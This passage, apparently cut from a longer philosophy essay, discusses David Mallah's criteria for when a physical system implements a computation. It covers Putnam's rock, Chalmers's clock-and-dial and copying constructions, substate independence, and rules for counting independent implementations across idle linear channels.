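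The argument assumes that extra neurons add mappings in the way extra magnitudes do, which nobody has shown. It also depends on which observers we compare. Whales have brains of 4,000 to 7,000 grams, against 1,300 to 1,700 for humans, so an exponential rule would make it astonishing that we are not whales. But Mallah calculates probabilities within a reference class, the set of observers among whom one might find oneself. A defender of the rule could exclude whales from that class, though excluding half of humanity would be much harder to justify.

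If no large switch brains exist anywhere, a rule that would give them a huge measure makes no false prediction about us. The observational argument therefore applies to them only if we assume that one rule covers every kind of system. Mallah accepts that assumption because he wants a general criterion that doesn't depend on the hardware. He reasons in a similar way against a measure that grows steeply with time.

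Tomasik connects this kind of evidence to ethics in a note he added to his post in 2012. He writes that if brain size doesn't affect the probability of being a given observer, it becomes more plausible that it doesn't affect moral weight either. This doesn't necessarily follow, since two brains could have the same number of experiences but at different intensities.

Mallah can't conclude from observation that size never matters. In the many-worlds interpretation, the squared amplitude of a branch is a kind of size, and *Counting implementations* acknowledges that it must affect the probabilities if that interpretation is correct. So he needs a criterion that removes the exponential growth but still allows measure to be proportional to something.

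## How does substate independence stop a rock from computing everything?

Mallah designed substate independence, a condition that applies within a single mapping, to prevent rocks and walls from counting as computers. If a rock carried out every computation, it would be pointless to ask how often a brain carries out a particular one. One of his proposals for counting implementations also uses this condition.

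### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a formal machine with a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them. Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* and then tries to repair it.

Putnam takes an object such as a rock and a period such as 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. He groups together all the states the rock passes through in each of the seven minutes. For the rock to implement an automaton that alternates between A and B, we let A stand for any state from the odd-numbered minutes and B for any state from the even-numbered ones. The rock then goes through ABABABA. For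 a different automaton, we would group the minutes differently.

Searle makes a similar claim, in less detail, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He says the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall, he argues, would run any program, including any the brain runs. If running the right program is enough for a mind, the rock and the wall have minds of every kind. Putnam concluded that computation can't be the foundation of a theory of mind.

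Chalmers sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out Putnam's groups, and we need an objective line if it is an objective matter whether something has a mind. So he doesn't rely on the reply that the groups are unnatural because the rock's states in the first and third minutes have nothing in common.

He objects instead to how Putnam treats the transitions. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go from A to B however it came to be in A. Putnam shows only that it did so on one occasion. If a truck had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that belongs to neither group. The automaton may also have states that never come up in the run, and Putnam's mapping assigns no states of the rock to them. So Putnam has matched only one run of the automaton.

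### A clock and a dial

Both gaps are easy to fill. Chalmers adds a clock and a dial. A clock is any part of the system that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is any part that stays in whatever position someone puts it in. A rock may well have both. Chalmers suggests that radioactive decay might serve as the clock and marks on the surface as the dial.

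We can use them to imitate the two-switch box, whose rule keeps the first digit the same and changes the second digit if the first is 1. The mapping assigns a formal state to each combination of dial position and clock tick:

| Dial position | Tick 0 | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 4 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 |

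The dial is actually in position 1, so we fill in the top row with the run we want. We then give each of the other starting states its own dial position and write out the run that would follow. Every counterfactual transition is correct. If the dial had been in position 4, for example, the system would have started in 01 and stayed there, as the rule requires. Yet the clock's ticking is the only thing that happens in this system, since the dial never moves.

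Mallah gives a short algebraic proof in a blog post, *The Putnam-Searle-Chalmers Theorem* (2011). Let S be the dial setting, which stays constant, and T the clock reading, which increases by 1 at each step. We want the system to follow the rule X(t+1) = F(X(t)), where F can be any function. We choose a mapping M that covers every starting value of X at some dial setting, then fill in the rest so that M(S, T+1) = F(M(S, T)).

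At any moment, the formal state is M(S, T). One tick later, the dial has not moved and the clock has advanced by 1, so the formal state is M(S, T+1). We chose the mapping so that M(S, T+1) always equals F(M(S, T)), so the system follows the rule.

In one of the post's examples, F gives the Xth prime number. If the dial is at a setting that starts with 4, the system goes through 4, 7, 17 and 59, since 7 is the fourth prime, 17 the seventh and 59 the seventeenth. The clock and dial don't find these primes, so whoever writes out the mapping has to find them first. Mallah calls this a *false implementation*, since all the complicated dynamics are in the mapping.

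Chalmers accepts the result for automata without inputs and concludes that they are unsuitable for describing a mind. Such an automaton can only follow a fixed sequence of states from each starting point, so a system with a clock and a dial can implement it.

Adding inputs helps less than one might expect. If a system keeps a record of every input it has received, each history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state, and we can again write out a table. Chalmers compares a device that always outputs zero with a machine that tests whether each input is prime but outputs zero regardless. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the simple device implements the prime tester. By the same reasoning, any two people who would behave alike would have the same mental states if each carried a video camera to record inputs and a dial in one pocket.

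### A region for each substate

The table works because its formal states have no parts. We wrote them as pairs of digits, but we could have called them A, B, C and D without changing the construction.

Chalmers introduces the *combinatorial-state automaton* to deal with this problem. Its state is a list of substates, each of which must correspond to its own region of the physical system. The system must make the correct transition from every combination of substates, including combinations that never occur.

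The list would achieve nothing without the separate regions. We could define the first digit as 1 whenever the combination of clock and dial is in the top two rows of the table, and the second digit as 1 whenever the combination's cell ends in 1. The system would then nominally have two digits, and the clock and dial would still follow the rule. Chalmers shows that the same trick works for any automaton of this kind.

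Now suppose the first digit must come from the dial alone and the second from the clock alone. The computation requires the second digit's next value to depend on the first digit, but the clock advances in the same way wherever the dial points, so some transitions must be wrong. The false implementation then fails for the same reason as the box whose motor flips the second switch regardless of the first.

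Chalmers then found a false implementation that his own definition allows. The new value of one substate usually depends on what was in the other regions, so a region needs more than its own history. He therefore supposes that at each step every region receives a copy of the contents of all the regions. In a two-digit version, the left region might start with 1 and the right region with 0. One tick later, both contain 10. The right region now holds enough information to calculate the new second digit, so the mapping can assign 1 to the contents 10 and 01 and assign 0 to 00 and 11. After another tick both regions contain 1010, and the mapping needs a longer list of assignments. The regions are separate and the transitions are right from every starting state, but the machine only copies.

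The copies soon become too large for any real system. With three regions, as in Chalmers's example, the contents triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times their original length. A system that imitated a brain this way would outgrow the known universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity. Chalmers therefore concludes that no physically possible system could count as a mind by copying.

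He still thinks the copying system should not count, and he suggests two possible repairs without working out either. A definition might require a uniform causal mechanism behind each formal transition, or it might require the physical states to be causally relevant to what follows. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict in other cases. In a computer with virtual memory, for example, a variable's value can be in different places at different times, depending on where there is free space.

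### A scale that tests for primes

Mallah thinks the copying problem is more serious than Chalmers does, because a common object, a weighing scale, has the same defect. If the scale has several weights, each twice as heavy as the one before and each with its own spot on the scale, the pointer's position shows exactly which weights are present.

Suppose there are three weights, of 1, 2 and 4 units. Each weight stands for a binary digit, 1 if it is on the scale and 0 if it is not, so together they represent an input number from 0 to 7. The output is a single digit that we read from the pointer, and we want it to be 1 if the input is prime. We therefore assign 1 to the pointer readings 2, 3, 5 and 7, and 0 to the others.

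We can also change the code so that a missing 4-unit or 1-unit weight stands for 1, while a missing 2-unit weight still stands for 0. An empty scale then represents 101, or five.

| Weights on the scale | Pointer | Number in the first code | Prime? | Number in the second code | Prime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | No | 5 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No | 4 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes | 7 | Yes |
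| 2 and 1 | 3 | 3 | Yes | 6 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | No | 1 | No |
| 4 and 1 | 5 | 5 | Yes | 0 | No |
| 4 and 2 | 6 | 6 | No | 3 | Yes |
| 4, 2 and 1 | 7 | 7 | Yes | 2 | Yes |

Under the second code, an empty scale computes that five is prime. Mallah's version, which has more weights, computes that seventeen is prime. The mapping satisfies Chalmers's definition because the weights and pointer are in different places and the answer would be right for every combination. We can assign 0 or 1 to each of the eight readings as we like, so the scale computes all 256 possible yes-or-no functions of three digits.

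This false implementation lasts for only one step. With many weights, it also needs a very precise scale, because the heaviest of 100 weights would be about 6.3 × 10^29 times as heavy as the lightest. So exponential growth is a practical obstacle here as well. But even with three weights, Chalmers's definition wrongly counts a physically possible object as an implementation.

Mallah also dislikes using location at all. He wants a mathematical definition of implementation that applies to any system with states and laws, whether or not it has parts in space. Another of his reasons is that, in quantum mechanics, the parts of a computer might be in a superposition of many places. The regions they occupy would then overlap, but this shouldn't stop the computer from finding primes.

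### What the variables may reveal

An ordinary electronic circuit could test the same three-digit numbers and light a lamp if the number is prime. From the lit lamp alone, we could tell only that the number was 2, 3, 5 or 7, whereas from the scale's pointer at 5 we could tell exactly which weights were present. The circuit sorts the eight inputs into two groups, but the scale keeps them all apart, so the mapping has to do the sorting. Mallah's solution is to restrict what we could learn from the physical variables behind a substate, so that they don't provide enough information for the mapping to sort the inputs.

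In 2007, Mallah applied this idea only to substates at the same time step. We must not be able to work out a substate's value from the variables that determine the other substates. This excludes the clock and dial, because both digits depend on both parts, and the information needed to find one digit is also enough to find the other. It also excludes the copying system, since every region contains enough information to find all the current substates. But it doesn't exclude the scale if the mapping uses only the pointer at the second step, because there is then no other current substate.

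Mallah added a restriction on earlier substates in 2011. The 2014 paper contains both rules:

- *Earlier substates.* From the physical variables behind a substate and the dynamics of the system, it must not be possible to find the earlier substates that determined it, except when its formal value already provides enough information.
- *Current substates.* The physical variables behind a substate must not reveal the values of other substates at the same time step.

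The rule about earlier substates needs its exception, because without it no system could implement a memory. In the two-switch box, the first switch never moves, so we can infer from its position what the first digit was one step ago. We can infer the same thing from the digit itself.

The rule about current substates needs the same exception, although the 2014 wording doesn't include it there. After a program copies a bit, we can infer either bit from the other, and that should not disqualify the computer. Mallah's 2011 wording had the exception in both places.

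We can see why the rule about current substates is necessary if we replace the scale with a dial that has positions 0 to 7 and a lamp that lights from position 4 upwards. Positions 0 to 3 stand for the numbers 0, 1, 4 and 6, and positions 4 to 7 stand for 2, 3, 5 and 7. Each number is written as three binary digits. The lamp then lights exactly when the number is prime. We can't find the number from the lamp, so this mapping passes the rule about earlier substates. But all three digits come from one dial, and anyone who looks at the dial to find the first digit also learns the other two.

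The following table compares these systems. "Hidden" means that the physical variables reveal no more than the formal value does.

| System | Right transitions from every starting state? | Separate region for each substate? | Earlier substates hidden? | Other current substates hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-switch box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clock and dial, read as two digits | Yes | No | No | No |
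| Regions that copy everything | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Scale, with only the pointer read at the end | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Eight-position dial with a lamp | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| New clocks for each digit and step | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last system comes from Mallah's post *Counterfactual Computations or Generalized Causal Networks?* (2016). If each digit has its own clock, we can assign 0s and 1s to the clock readings to match any run we choose. If we also use a fresh set of clocks at every step, we can't work out the earlier digits from the current clocks. The mapping passes both independence rules, but it fails the counterfactual requirement because the second digit would still have taken the value assigned to its clock reading if the first digit had been different. A definition therefore needs both independence and the requirement about counterfactual transitions.

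A digital clock causes a different problem, because its digits are separate parts that affect each other. A two-digit binary clock cycles through 00, 01, 10 and 11, so it eventually gets from any state to any other. If a mapping could ignore the states in between, the clock might seem to follow every rule. To follow the rule of the two-switch box, it would have to go from 10 to 11, which takes one tick, from 11 to 10, which takes three, and from 00 back to 00, which takes four. Mallah therefore requires the waiting time to be the same for every starting state. No single waiting time gives the right result from all four states, so the clock doesn't implement the box's rule.

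Under these rules, a rock that contains a reliable clock still implements Putnam's alternation between A and B. Mallah mentions David Joslin's view that only something oscillatory should count as an oscillator, and describes a restriction on mappings that would ensure this, but he sees no need for it in complex systems. A bit that we read from a steadily advancing clock can't serve as an input to a nontrivial step, such as a logic gate, unless something in the system actually oscillates. The rock therefore implements some very simple computations, but a mind presumably requires much more.

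This would probably not satisfy Searle, who concedes that a tighter definition could stop the wall from running every program. His deeper objection is that 0s and 1s are not physical features like mass, so a system computes only relative to someone who interprets it. Chalmers replies, much as Mallah does with the rubber ball, that an observer can only choose which of a system's computations to describe.

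Other philosophers disagree about how much of the problem remains. Giunti (2017), in *What is a physical realization*, thinks the arguments of Putnam and Searle are clearly flawed but show the need for a precise definition. Hemmo and Shenker, in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, still regard Putnam's discovery as a deep difficulty for functionalism.

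### Rows, columns and relabelled chains

Mallah describes his two rules as sufficient for independence but not necessary, because they exclude some systems that seem perfectly legitimate. For example, take a grid of nine cells, one of which holds a 1:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We would like a mapping with two substates, the row and column of the 1, which here are 2 and 3. But the same nine cells determine both substates, so the mapping breaks the rule about current substates. Yet the row and column are different aspects of the 1's position, and neither depends on the mapping.

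Mallah deals with such cases through *inheritance*. If we swap the contents of columns 1 and 3, the 1 moves left but stays in row 2. The row substate therefore depends on the row labels but not the column labels. In Mallah's terms, it inherits the row label and "disinherits" the column label. When we test for independence, we ignore anything we could learn only from disinherited labels. Someone who knows what is in the grid but not which column is which can find the row of the 1 but not its column. If we scramble the rows instead, they can find only the column. So the two substates are independent after all.

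Extra labels don't necessarily violate independence. If every cell also has a serial number from 1 to 9, the occupied cell's number gives both its row and its column. Mallah lets us leave the serial numbers out of the test because we can find the row and column without them.

Mallah's approach to quantum mechanics depends on inheritance. A wavefunction assigns a value to every possible arrangement of all the particles in a system, so the position of each particle depends on the whole wavefunction, much as the row and column depend on the whole grid. Without inheritance, we couldn't treat the positions of two switches as independent bits. Since all known computers are quantum systems, the rules would exclude ordinary computers, which they are supposed to include.

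However, the cells must actually form a grid. Suppose instead that the nine cells form a chain and the 1 moves to the next cell at every tick, so that the system is just a clock. We could still label each cell with a row number and a column number, as if the chain were an unravelled grid. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to assign the nine pairs, and each makes the row and column of the 1 change in a different order. With a longer chain and a third number that the mapping ignores, pairs could also repeat. Mallah points out that we could relabel a long enough chain as a grid with many dimensions and so obtain any number of digital variables with any dynamics we wanted.

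He therefore requires the labels in a computation to come from labels the underlying system already has. A cell in the chain has only one label, its place in the line, and the row and column numbers both depend on it. A mapping may still treat each pair of numbers as a single substate with nine possible values, but that is a different computation, without two parts that could interact.

The relabelling is easy to miss because the cells of the supposed grid are still independent of each other, each depending on a different cell of the chain. The problem arises when we use this grid to implement a further computation with separate row and column substates. Mallah wants a system that implements one computation to also implement whatever that computation implements, so if he allowed the grid, he would have to allow the row and column too.

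### Memory locations and pointer positions

The ban on new labels is too strict for ordinary computers, because a computer's memory can be one long row of locations even when a program uses it to store a rectangular picture. Mallah allows for such programs through *transference*, which lets labels come from the transition rules of a computation that the system already implements.

For example, suppose that memory locations 1 and 2 hold the numbers x and y, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. At every step the program updates location 3 + x + 3y, so if x is 2 and y is 1, it updates location 8. The nine locations from 3 to 11 form a grid, because x and y determine which of them the program changes. A mapping is therefore allowed to label these locations with x and y. The relabelled chain has no such structure, since the 1 would move to the next cell however we labelled the cells.

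Wiring can also provide labels. A heap of switches in no particular order might be wired so that each responds only to a few others, in the same pattern as neighbours on a grid. The heap then works like a grid, so Mallah allows a mapping to treat it as one. He adds that we must check in such cases that trivial systems don't end up performing complicated computations. He gives examples of acceptable transference but no general proof that it is safe.

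The last exception concerns small physical differences that don't matter to a computation. In a real circuit, the output might be 5.00 volts for one set of inputs and 5.01 volts for another, though both voltages stand for 1. Anyone with an accurate enough voltmeter could tell which inputs produced the output, so the circuit would fail the rule about earlier substates. Mallah calls such differences *fine structure*. He divides the possible values into ranges that don't overlap, requires every value within a range to stand for the same formal state, and treats each range as a single value when he tests for independence.

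With this exception, the weighing scale can compute some functions. Suppose the output is 1 if the pointer is at 4 or above. We need only two ranges, 0 to 3 and 4 to 7. If the pointer is in the upper range, we know that the 4-unit weight is present, but we could also learn that from the output digit. The prime test still fails. The readings 2 and 3 can share a range, but 5 needs its own, because 4 and 6 are not prime. When the pointer is in that range, we know which of the three weights are present, while from the output digit we know only that the number is prime.

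## Does substate independence also stop overcounting?

Substate independence keeps the digits inside one mapping separate, so we might also use it to keep mappings separate from each other. Mallah called this a natural choice in 2007, when he listed it as MCII #1. Ten years later, in *Counting implementations*, he described it only as a hypothesis to explore, and two weeks later he rejected it in *Independence Criteria for Implementations*.

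Under this *substate-style criterion*, we take two mappings from one physical system to the same computation and apply both at once. This gives two formal states at each moment, which we treat together as the state of a larger computation containing two copies of the original. The two implementations are independent if the combined mapping is valid, which requires the digits of both copies to pass the rules together. The measure is the largest number of copies that one valid larger computation can contain.

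Two separate two-switch boxes easily satisfy substate independence. If one starts at 10 and the other at 01, the combined state is 1001, and the next state is 1101. Each of the four digits comes from its own switch, and we can't infer anything about one switch from another, so we count two implementations.

### Two copies from the same switches

The criterion gives a different result for the box whose switches have three magnitudes. Its four mappings differ only in their lists of magnitudes, and every list contains 2. If we combine the mapping that recognises 1 and 2 with the one that recognises 2 and 3, the combined mapping covers only boxes at magnitude 2. A box at (+2, -2) is in the combined state 1010 and moves to 1111.

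These transitions are correct, but the first and third digits both come from the first switch, and the second and fourth from the second switch. Reading the first switch to find the first digit also reveals the third, which breaks the rule about current substates. Every other pair of lists fails in the same way, so the largest independent set has one member, and the count falls from four to one. With n magnitudes, it falls from 2^(n-1) to one.

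The rule has an exception for anything we could already infer from a digit's formal value. The exception doesn't apply here, even though the first and third digits are always equal in this box. The larger computation consists of two independent copies, and each can be in any of its four states regardless of the other's state, so a 1 in one copy implies nothing about the other. We learn the third digit from the switch, not from the first digit. Of the sixteen combined states, this box can only be in 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111.

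The criterion also removes the extra mappings in the ball computer, whether they come from unused channels, parts of balls or reflected light. In each case, the physical variables that one mapping uses reveal the digits of the others, so the count is one, as Mallah thinks it should be.

### One dial for two machines

Mallah nevertheless considers the criterion too strict. His example is a variable with four possible values, labeled 00, 01, 10 and 11. Within one computation, the two digits can't count as separate bits, for the same reason that the eight-position dial couldn't supply three separate bits. But Mallah sees no problem with using one digit in one implementation and the other in a different implementation, as long as each implementation is valid by itself.

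We can build such a machine from two of the two-switch boxes by replacing their first switches with one shared dial. The dial has positions 0 to 3, or 00, 01, 10 and 11 in binary. At every tick, the left motor flips the left switch if the dial is at 2 or 3, where the first bit is 1, and the right motor flips the right switch if the dial is at 1 or 3, where the second bit is 1.

Each side carries out the two-switch computation, taking its first digit from the dial and its second from its own switch. The dial and the two switches have sixteen possible arrangements, one for every combination of a left state and a right state. Either side can therefore start in any state, whatever state the other starts in, as with two separate boxes. But the count under the substate-style criterion is one, because both first digits come from the same dial, and anyone who looks at it to find one digit also learns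 the other.

Some ordinary flash memory stores two bits in each cell as one of four levels of charge. Suppose two copies of a program kept their data in the same cells, one using the first bit of each cell and the other using the second. They would count as one implementation, but moving one copy's data to different cells would make them count as two.

Mallah presents this objection as an intuition, but we can also give a reason for treating the two cases differently. A contrived mapping can fake the influence that the digits of a single computation have on each other, but the two copies in the larger computation never affect each other, so there is no influence between them to fake. Letting two machines share a dial also doesn't make a rock count as a computer, because each copy must still pass the rules on its own.

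### Sums over idle channels

Mallah also found systems for which the criterion is too lax. He imagines N channels that can all perform the same kinds of computation and have *linear* dynamics, meaning that the effects of separate causes add up. Small ripples on a pond are roughly linear, since they pass through each other unchanged. Channel 1 performs a computation while the other channels stay at rest. In a quantum system, the wavefunction would be zero in the other channels and remain zero.

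A mapping can add up the corresponding quantities in several channels and take its digits from the total. Suppose the state x of each channel changes to L(x) at every step. In a linear system, the total over channels 1, 3 and 5 changes in the same way:

L(x₁) + L(x₃) + L(x₅) = L(x₁ + x₃ + x₅)

The total therefore makes the right transition from every starting state, even those where the other channels are active. While the other channels are at rest, they add zero, so the total equals the state of channel 1. Every group of channels that includes channel 1 then gives a mapping to the run that channel 1 performs.

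We can use the two-switch boxes as channels if we count only whether the number of switches that are up is odd or even. Suppose there are three boxes, with box 1 at 10 and the other two staying at 00. Each mapping is based on a group of boxes. The first digit is 1 if an odd number of the group's first switches are up, and 0 otherwise. The second digit follows the same rule for the second switches.

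| States of boxes 1, 2 and 3 | Box 1 only | Boxes 1 and 2 | Boxes 1 and 3 | All three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 00, 00 (actual) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10, 10, 00 | 10 | 00 | 10 | 00 |
| 10, 00, 01 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |

All four mappings follow the rule. In the middle row, for example, boxes 1 and 2 both move from 10 to 11, so both of their second switches are up. Two is even, so the total stays at 00.

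Two lists of magnitudes gave the same formal state whenever both applied, but these mappings can disagree. If we know the states of boxes 1 and 2, we still can't find the total for boxes 1 and 3, because box 3 could be in any state, and the same is true in reverse. The two mappings therefore pass the substate-style criterion and count as two implementations, although only box 1 is doing anything.

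A ban on totals would also exclude ordinary computers, because the voltage in a circuit depends on a great many electrons at once. In Mallah's 2014 paper, the mappings for quantum systems define a particle's position as an average over the wavefunction.

### Pairs or all at once

As with the ball channels, there are 2^(N-1) mappings, but Mallah notes that this overestimates the number of independent ones. In any independent pair, each mapping must include a channel that the other leaves out. For example, a mapping that uses channels 1, 3, 5 and 8 is independent of one that uses channels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. But a mapping that uses all the odd-numbered channels is not independent of one that uses every channel, because the state of every channel determines the state of the odd ones.

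Mallah doesn't calculate how many mappings remain, but we can with a theorem Emanuel Sperner published in 1928. If no group may contain another, we get the most groups from a set of m things by taking all those of size m/2 (rounded down if m is odd). Every mapping here includes channel 1, so only the choice among the N - 1 idle channels matters. With N = 5, there are four idle channels and 16 mappings, and the largest collection consists of the six that include exactly two idle channels.

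We can check this case by adding the four idle channels to an empty group one at a time. There are 24 possible orders, and in each order every new group contains the previous one. A collection in which no group contains another can therefore include at most one group from each order. A given pair of channels appears as a group in four of the orders, since there are two ways to arrange the pair and two ways to arrange the rest. A group of any other size appears in at least six. Each group in the collection therefore appears in at least four of the 24 orders, so the collection has at most six groups.

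With N = 11, the same theorem gives 252 of 1,024 mappings. When N is large, every two extra channels multiply the number by almost four, so it still grows exponentially.

This calculation compares mappings only in pairs. In 2007, Mallah considered whether that is enough, using three variables that always satisfy v1 + v2 + v3 = 0. Knowing one variable doesn't tell us either of the others, so mappings that each rely on a different variable are independent in pairs. But if v1 is 3 and v2 is -5, then v3 must be 2. So we count three implementations if we compare the mappings in pairs, but only two if we require all of them to be independent at once.

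Mallah chose simultaneous independence as the default, but he didn't repeat this in 2017, when he corrected the channel example by comparing pairs. His rules for substates don't settle the matter either. The 2007 version tests whether the variables behind all the other substates together reveal a given substate, so v1, v2 and v3 would fail. His 2014 version tests what the variables behind a single substate reveal about the others, so all three would pass.

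If the channel mappings must all be independent at once, each needs a channel that no other mapping uses. Otherwise, someone who knew the channels behind all the other mappings could work out its total too. Since every mapping uses channel 1, each needs an idle channel of its own, so there can be at most N - 1 mappings. Pairing channel 1 with each idle channel in turn reaches this limit.

| Channels | All mappings | Independent in pairs | Independent all at once | Intuitive count |
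|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 11 | 1,024 | 252 | 10 | 1 |
| 21 | 1,048,576 | 184,756 | 20 | 1 |
| 101 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 1.0 × 10^29 | 100 | 1 |

Comparing copies in pairs doesn't fit the idea of one larger computation that contains them all. With eleven boxes, the 252 copies would have 252 first digits, all coming from eleven switches. Eleven switches have only 2,048 possible arrangements, whereas 252 independent digits would have about 7 × 10^75. The criterion is therefore better interpreted as requiring all the copies to be independent simultaneously, which removes the exponential growth.

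### Switching on the idle boxes

But N - 1 is still the wrong answer. Mallah thinks the number of channels shouldn't matter, because nothing is happening outside channel 1. Even someone who shares Almond's view of redundant hardware could object, since redundant hardware takes part in the computation, while the idle boxes stay at 00.

The result looks even stranger if we switch the idle boxes on. When only box 1 runs, the count is ten. When all eleven boxes run from 10, we can use a separate mapping for each box, and the count is eleven, so switching on ten more machines adds only one implementation. Someone who thinks more hardware means more experience should find this as hard to accept as Mallah does.

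Mallah's 2007 preprint gives a related example of a quantum particle whose wavefunction has two components, one for each direction of its spin. In each component, the particle's average position swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, and a mapping can follow either component. The count is two if both components have some amplitude and one if one of them is empty. A magnetic field that mixed the components unpredictably would also reduce the count to one, because only their total would still swing regularly. Adding an empty component to the total gives no extra implementations here, since N - 1 is 1 when N is 2, so the problem with idle channels doesn't appear in this example.

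Substate independence reveals another problem, which is that the count can rise when part of the wavefunction enters a previously empty region. Mallah realised that a distant event could then change the measure of a computer it had never touched. He replied that no region is ever completely empty, and that for a digital computer one could choose mappings that change over time to keep the count roughly the same.

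For the spinning particle, he also suggested treating the two components as a single composite substate, so that the count is always one. If we did the same with the boxes, a running box would count once no matter how many idle boxes stood next to it. But eleven running boxes would also count only once, because we could no longer treat the boxes' states as separate variables.

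## Is it enough that two implementations could have started in different states?

The substate-style criterion compares the physical variables behind two mappings. Mallah's alternative, which he called MCII #2 in 2007, compares only formal states. Under it, the implementations given by several mappings of one system are independent if someone who could choose the system's starting conditions could start each of them in any of its formal states, whatever states the others started in. This condition is called *full independence*.

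*Independence Criteria for Implementations* words the requirement slightly differently, saying that knowing one mapping and the formal state it gives must not limit the states that the other mappings give. This later wording doesn't mention starting states, but the difference rarely matters, because the starting state and the computation's rule together fix every state that follows.

Full independence can't replace substate independence within a mapping. The three digits of the eight-position dial can take any combination of values, so they would pass a test of full independence, and the dial would count as three separate bits. Mallah therefore uses full independence only to compare mappings that have already passed all the other tests.

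### Switches, balls, dials and duplicates

For the box whose switches have three magnitudes, full independence gives a count of one, the same as the substate-style criterion. Any two of its lists contain magnitude 2, and when both lists apply, both mappings use the same signs. One implementation therefore couldn't start in 10 while the other started in 11.

The ball computer also counts as one implementation. Suppose one mapping includes channels 1 and 2, and another includes channels 1 and 3. With only one set of balls, both mappings can apply only when the balls are in channel 1, and then they give the same state. *Counting implementations* points out that two mappings that follow different parts of a ball must also agree, because the ball has to stay whole.

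The two machines with a shared dial now count as two, as Mallah wanted, because it no longer matters that both first digits come from the same dial.

Some philosophers would find this worrying. *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* argues that Chalmers's theory of implementation allows one physical system to have two different, complete minds, and that this is a problem for computationalism. Full independence doesn't rule out such minds. If two mappings to conscious computations are both valid, and the computations could be in any combination of states, both count. The shared dial is a mild case, since each machine also has its own switch.

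Full independence also gives the right count for any number of Pruss's duplicates. If two composites share a copy, both must be in the same state as that copy, so they are not independent. Each copy can therefore appear in only one member of an independent set, and ten copies count as ten minds instead of 1,023.

### Idle channels still count

Full independence fails for linear channels, where a mapping can take its digits from a total over several channels. For example, three boxes have two switches each, and only box 1 is running. One mapping uses box 1 alone, another uses boxes 1 and 2, and a third uses boxes 1 and 3. Each mapping's digits record whether the number of switches that are up in its boxes is odd or even.

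Suppose we want these three mappings to start in 10, 01 and 11. The first mapping reads only box 1, so we set box 1 to 10. We then set box 2 to 11 so that boxes 1 and 2 total 01, and box 3 to 01 so that boxes 1 and 3 total 11. The same method works for any three states, because we can set each idle box to correct its own total without changing the others. All three mappings therefore pass, even though boxes 2 and 3 do nothing.

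In general, we can set the totals freely whenever they are *linearly independent*, meaning that none of them is the sum of some of the others. With N boxes, we can always find N such totals that include box 1, by taking box 1 alone and pairing it with each idle box. We can't find more than N, because the boxes have only 4^N possible arrangements and k fully independent mappings need 4^k.

So the count is N. This is one more than under the substate-style criterion, which excluded the mapping based on box 1 alone because box 1's state could be worked out from the variables used in the other mappings. If all eleven boxes run, the count is also eleven, so switching on the ten idle boxes doesn't change it.

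If we compared the mappings only in pairs, all 2^(N-1) would pass, because we can freely set the totals of any two different groups. Even the pair that Mallah gave as an example of dependence would pass, in which one mapping uses the odd-numbered channels and the other uses every channel. Full independence therefore removes the exponential growth here only if we require all the mappings to be independent at once.

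In 2007 Mallah saw this leniency as an advantage. In his example of a spinning particle, the substate-style count fell from two to one when one component of the wavefunction was empty, a result he called pathological. Full independence keeps the count at two, because a mapping can follow a different direction of spin that mixes the two components. But an empty component is much like an idle channel, and by 2017 he thought idle channels should add nothing to the count.

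### Change in Private

In *Independence Criteria for Implementations*, Mallah keeps full independence and adds a condition called *Change in Private*. It applies when a mapping relies on a part of the system that another mapping in the set doesn't use. If the mapping uses this private part to determine a digit, the digit may differ only if the private part differs too. Where the private part stays the same, the mapping must leave the other formal values unassigned. The condition applies at the start and at every later step, and it doesn't restrict the parts that the mappings share.

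One mapping uses boxes 1 and 2 and another uses boxes 1 and 3, so only the first uses box 2. Box 1 starts at 10 and box 2 at 00, so their total is 10. If box 1 had started at 11 instead, the total would have been 11. The total's second digit would have changed without any change in box 2, so the first mapping fails.

The same thing happens with any two groups that include box 1. Since the groups differ, at least one includes an idle box that the other leaves out. That box is private to one group's mapping, but box 1 can change the total while the idle box stays at rest. No two of these mappings can count together, so the count is one, however many idle boxes there are.

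Two separate machines still count as two. If boxes 1 and 2 both run from 10, we can use one mapping for each box. Each box is entirely private to its mapping, and neither mapping can give a different state unless its own box is in a different state. The machines with the shared dial also meet the condition. Each machine takes its first digit from the dial, where the condition doesn't apply, and its second digit from a private switch, which must be in a different position if the digit is different.

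| Boxes | Box 1 running, substate-style criterion | Box 1 running, full independence | Box 1 running, with Change in Private | All boxes running, with Change in Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 11 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| 101 | 100 | 101 | 1 | 101 |

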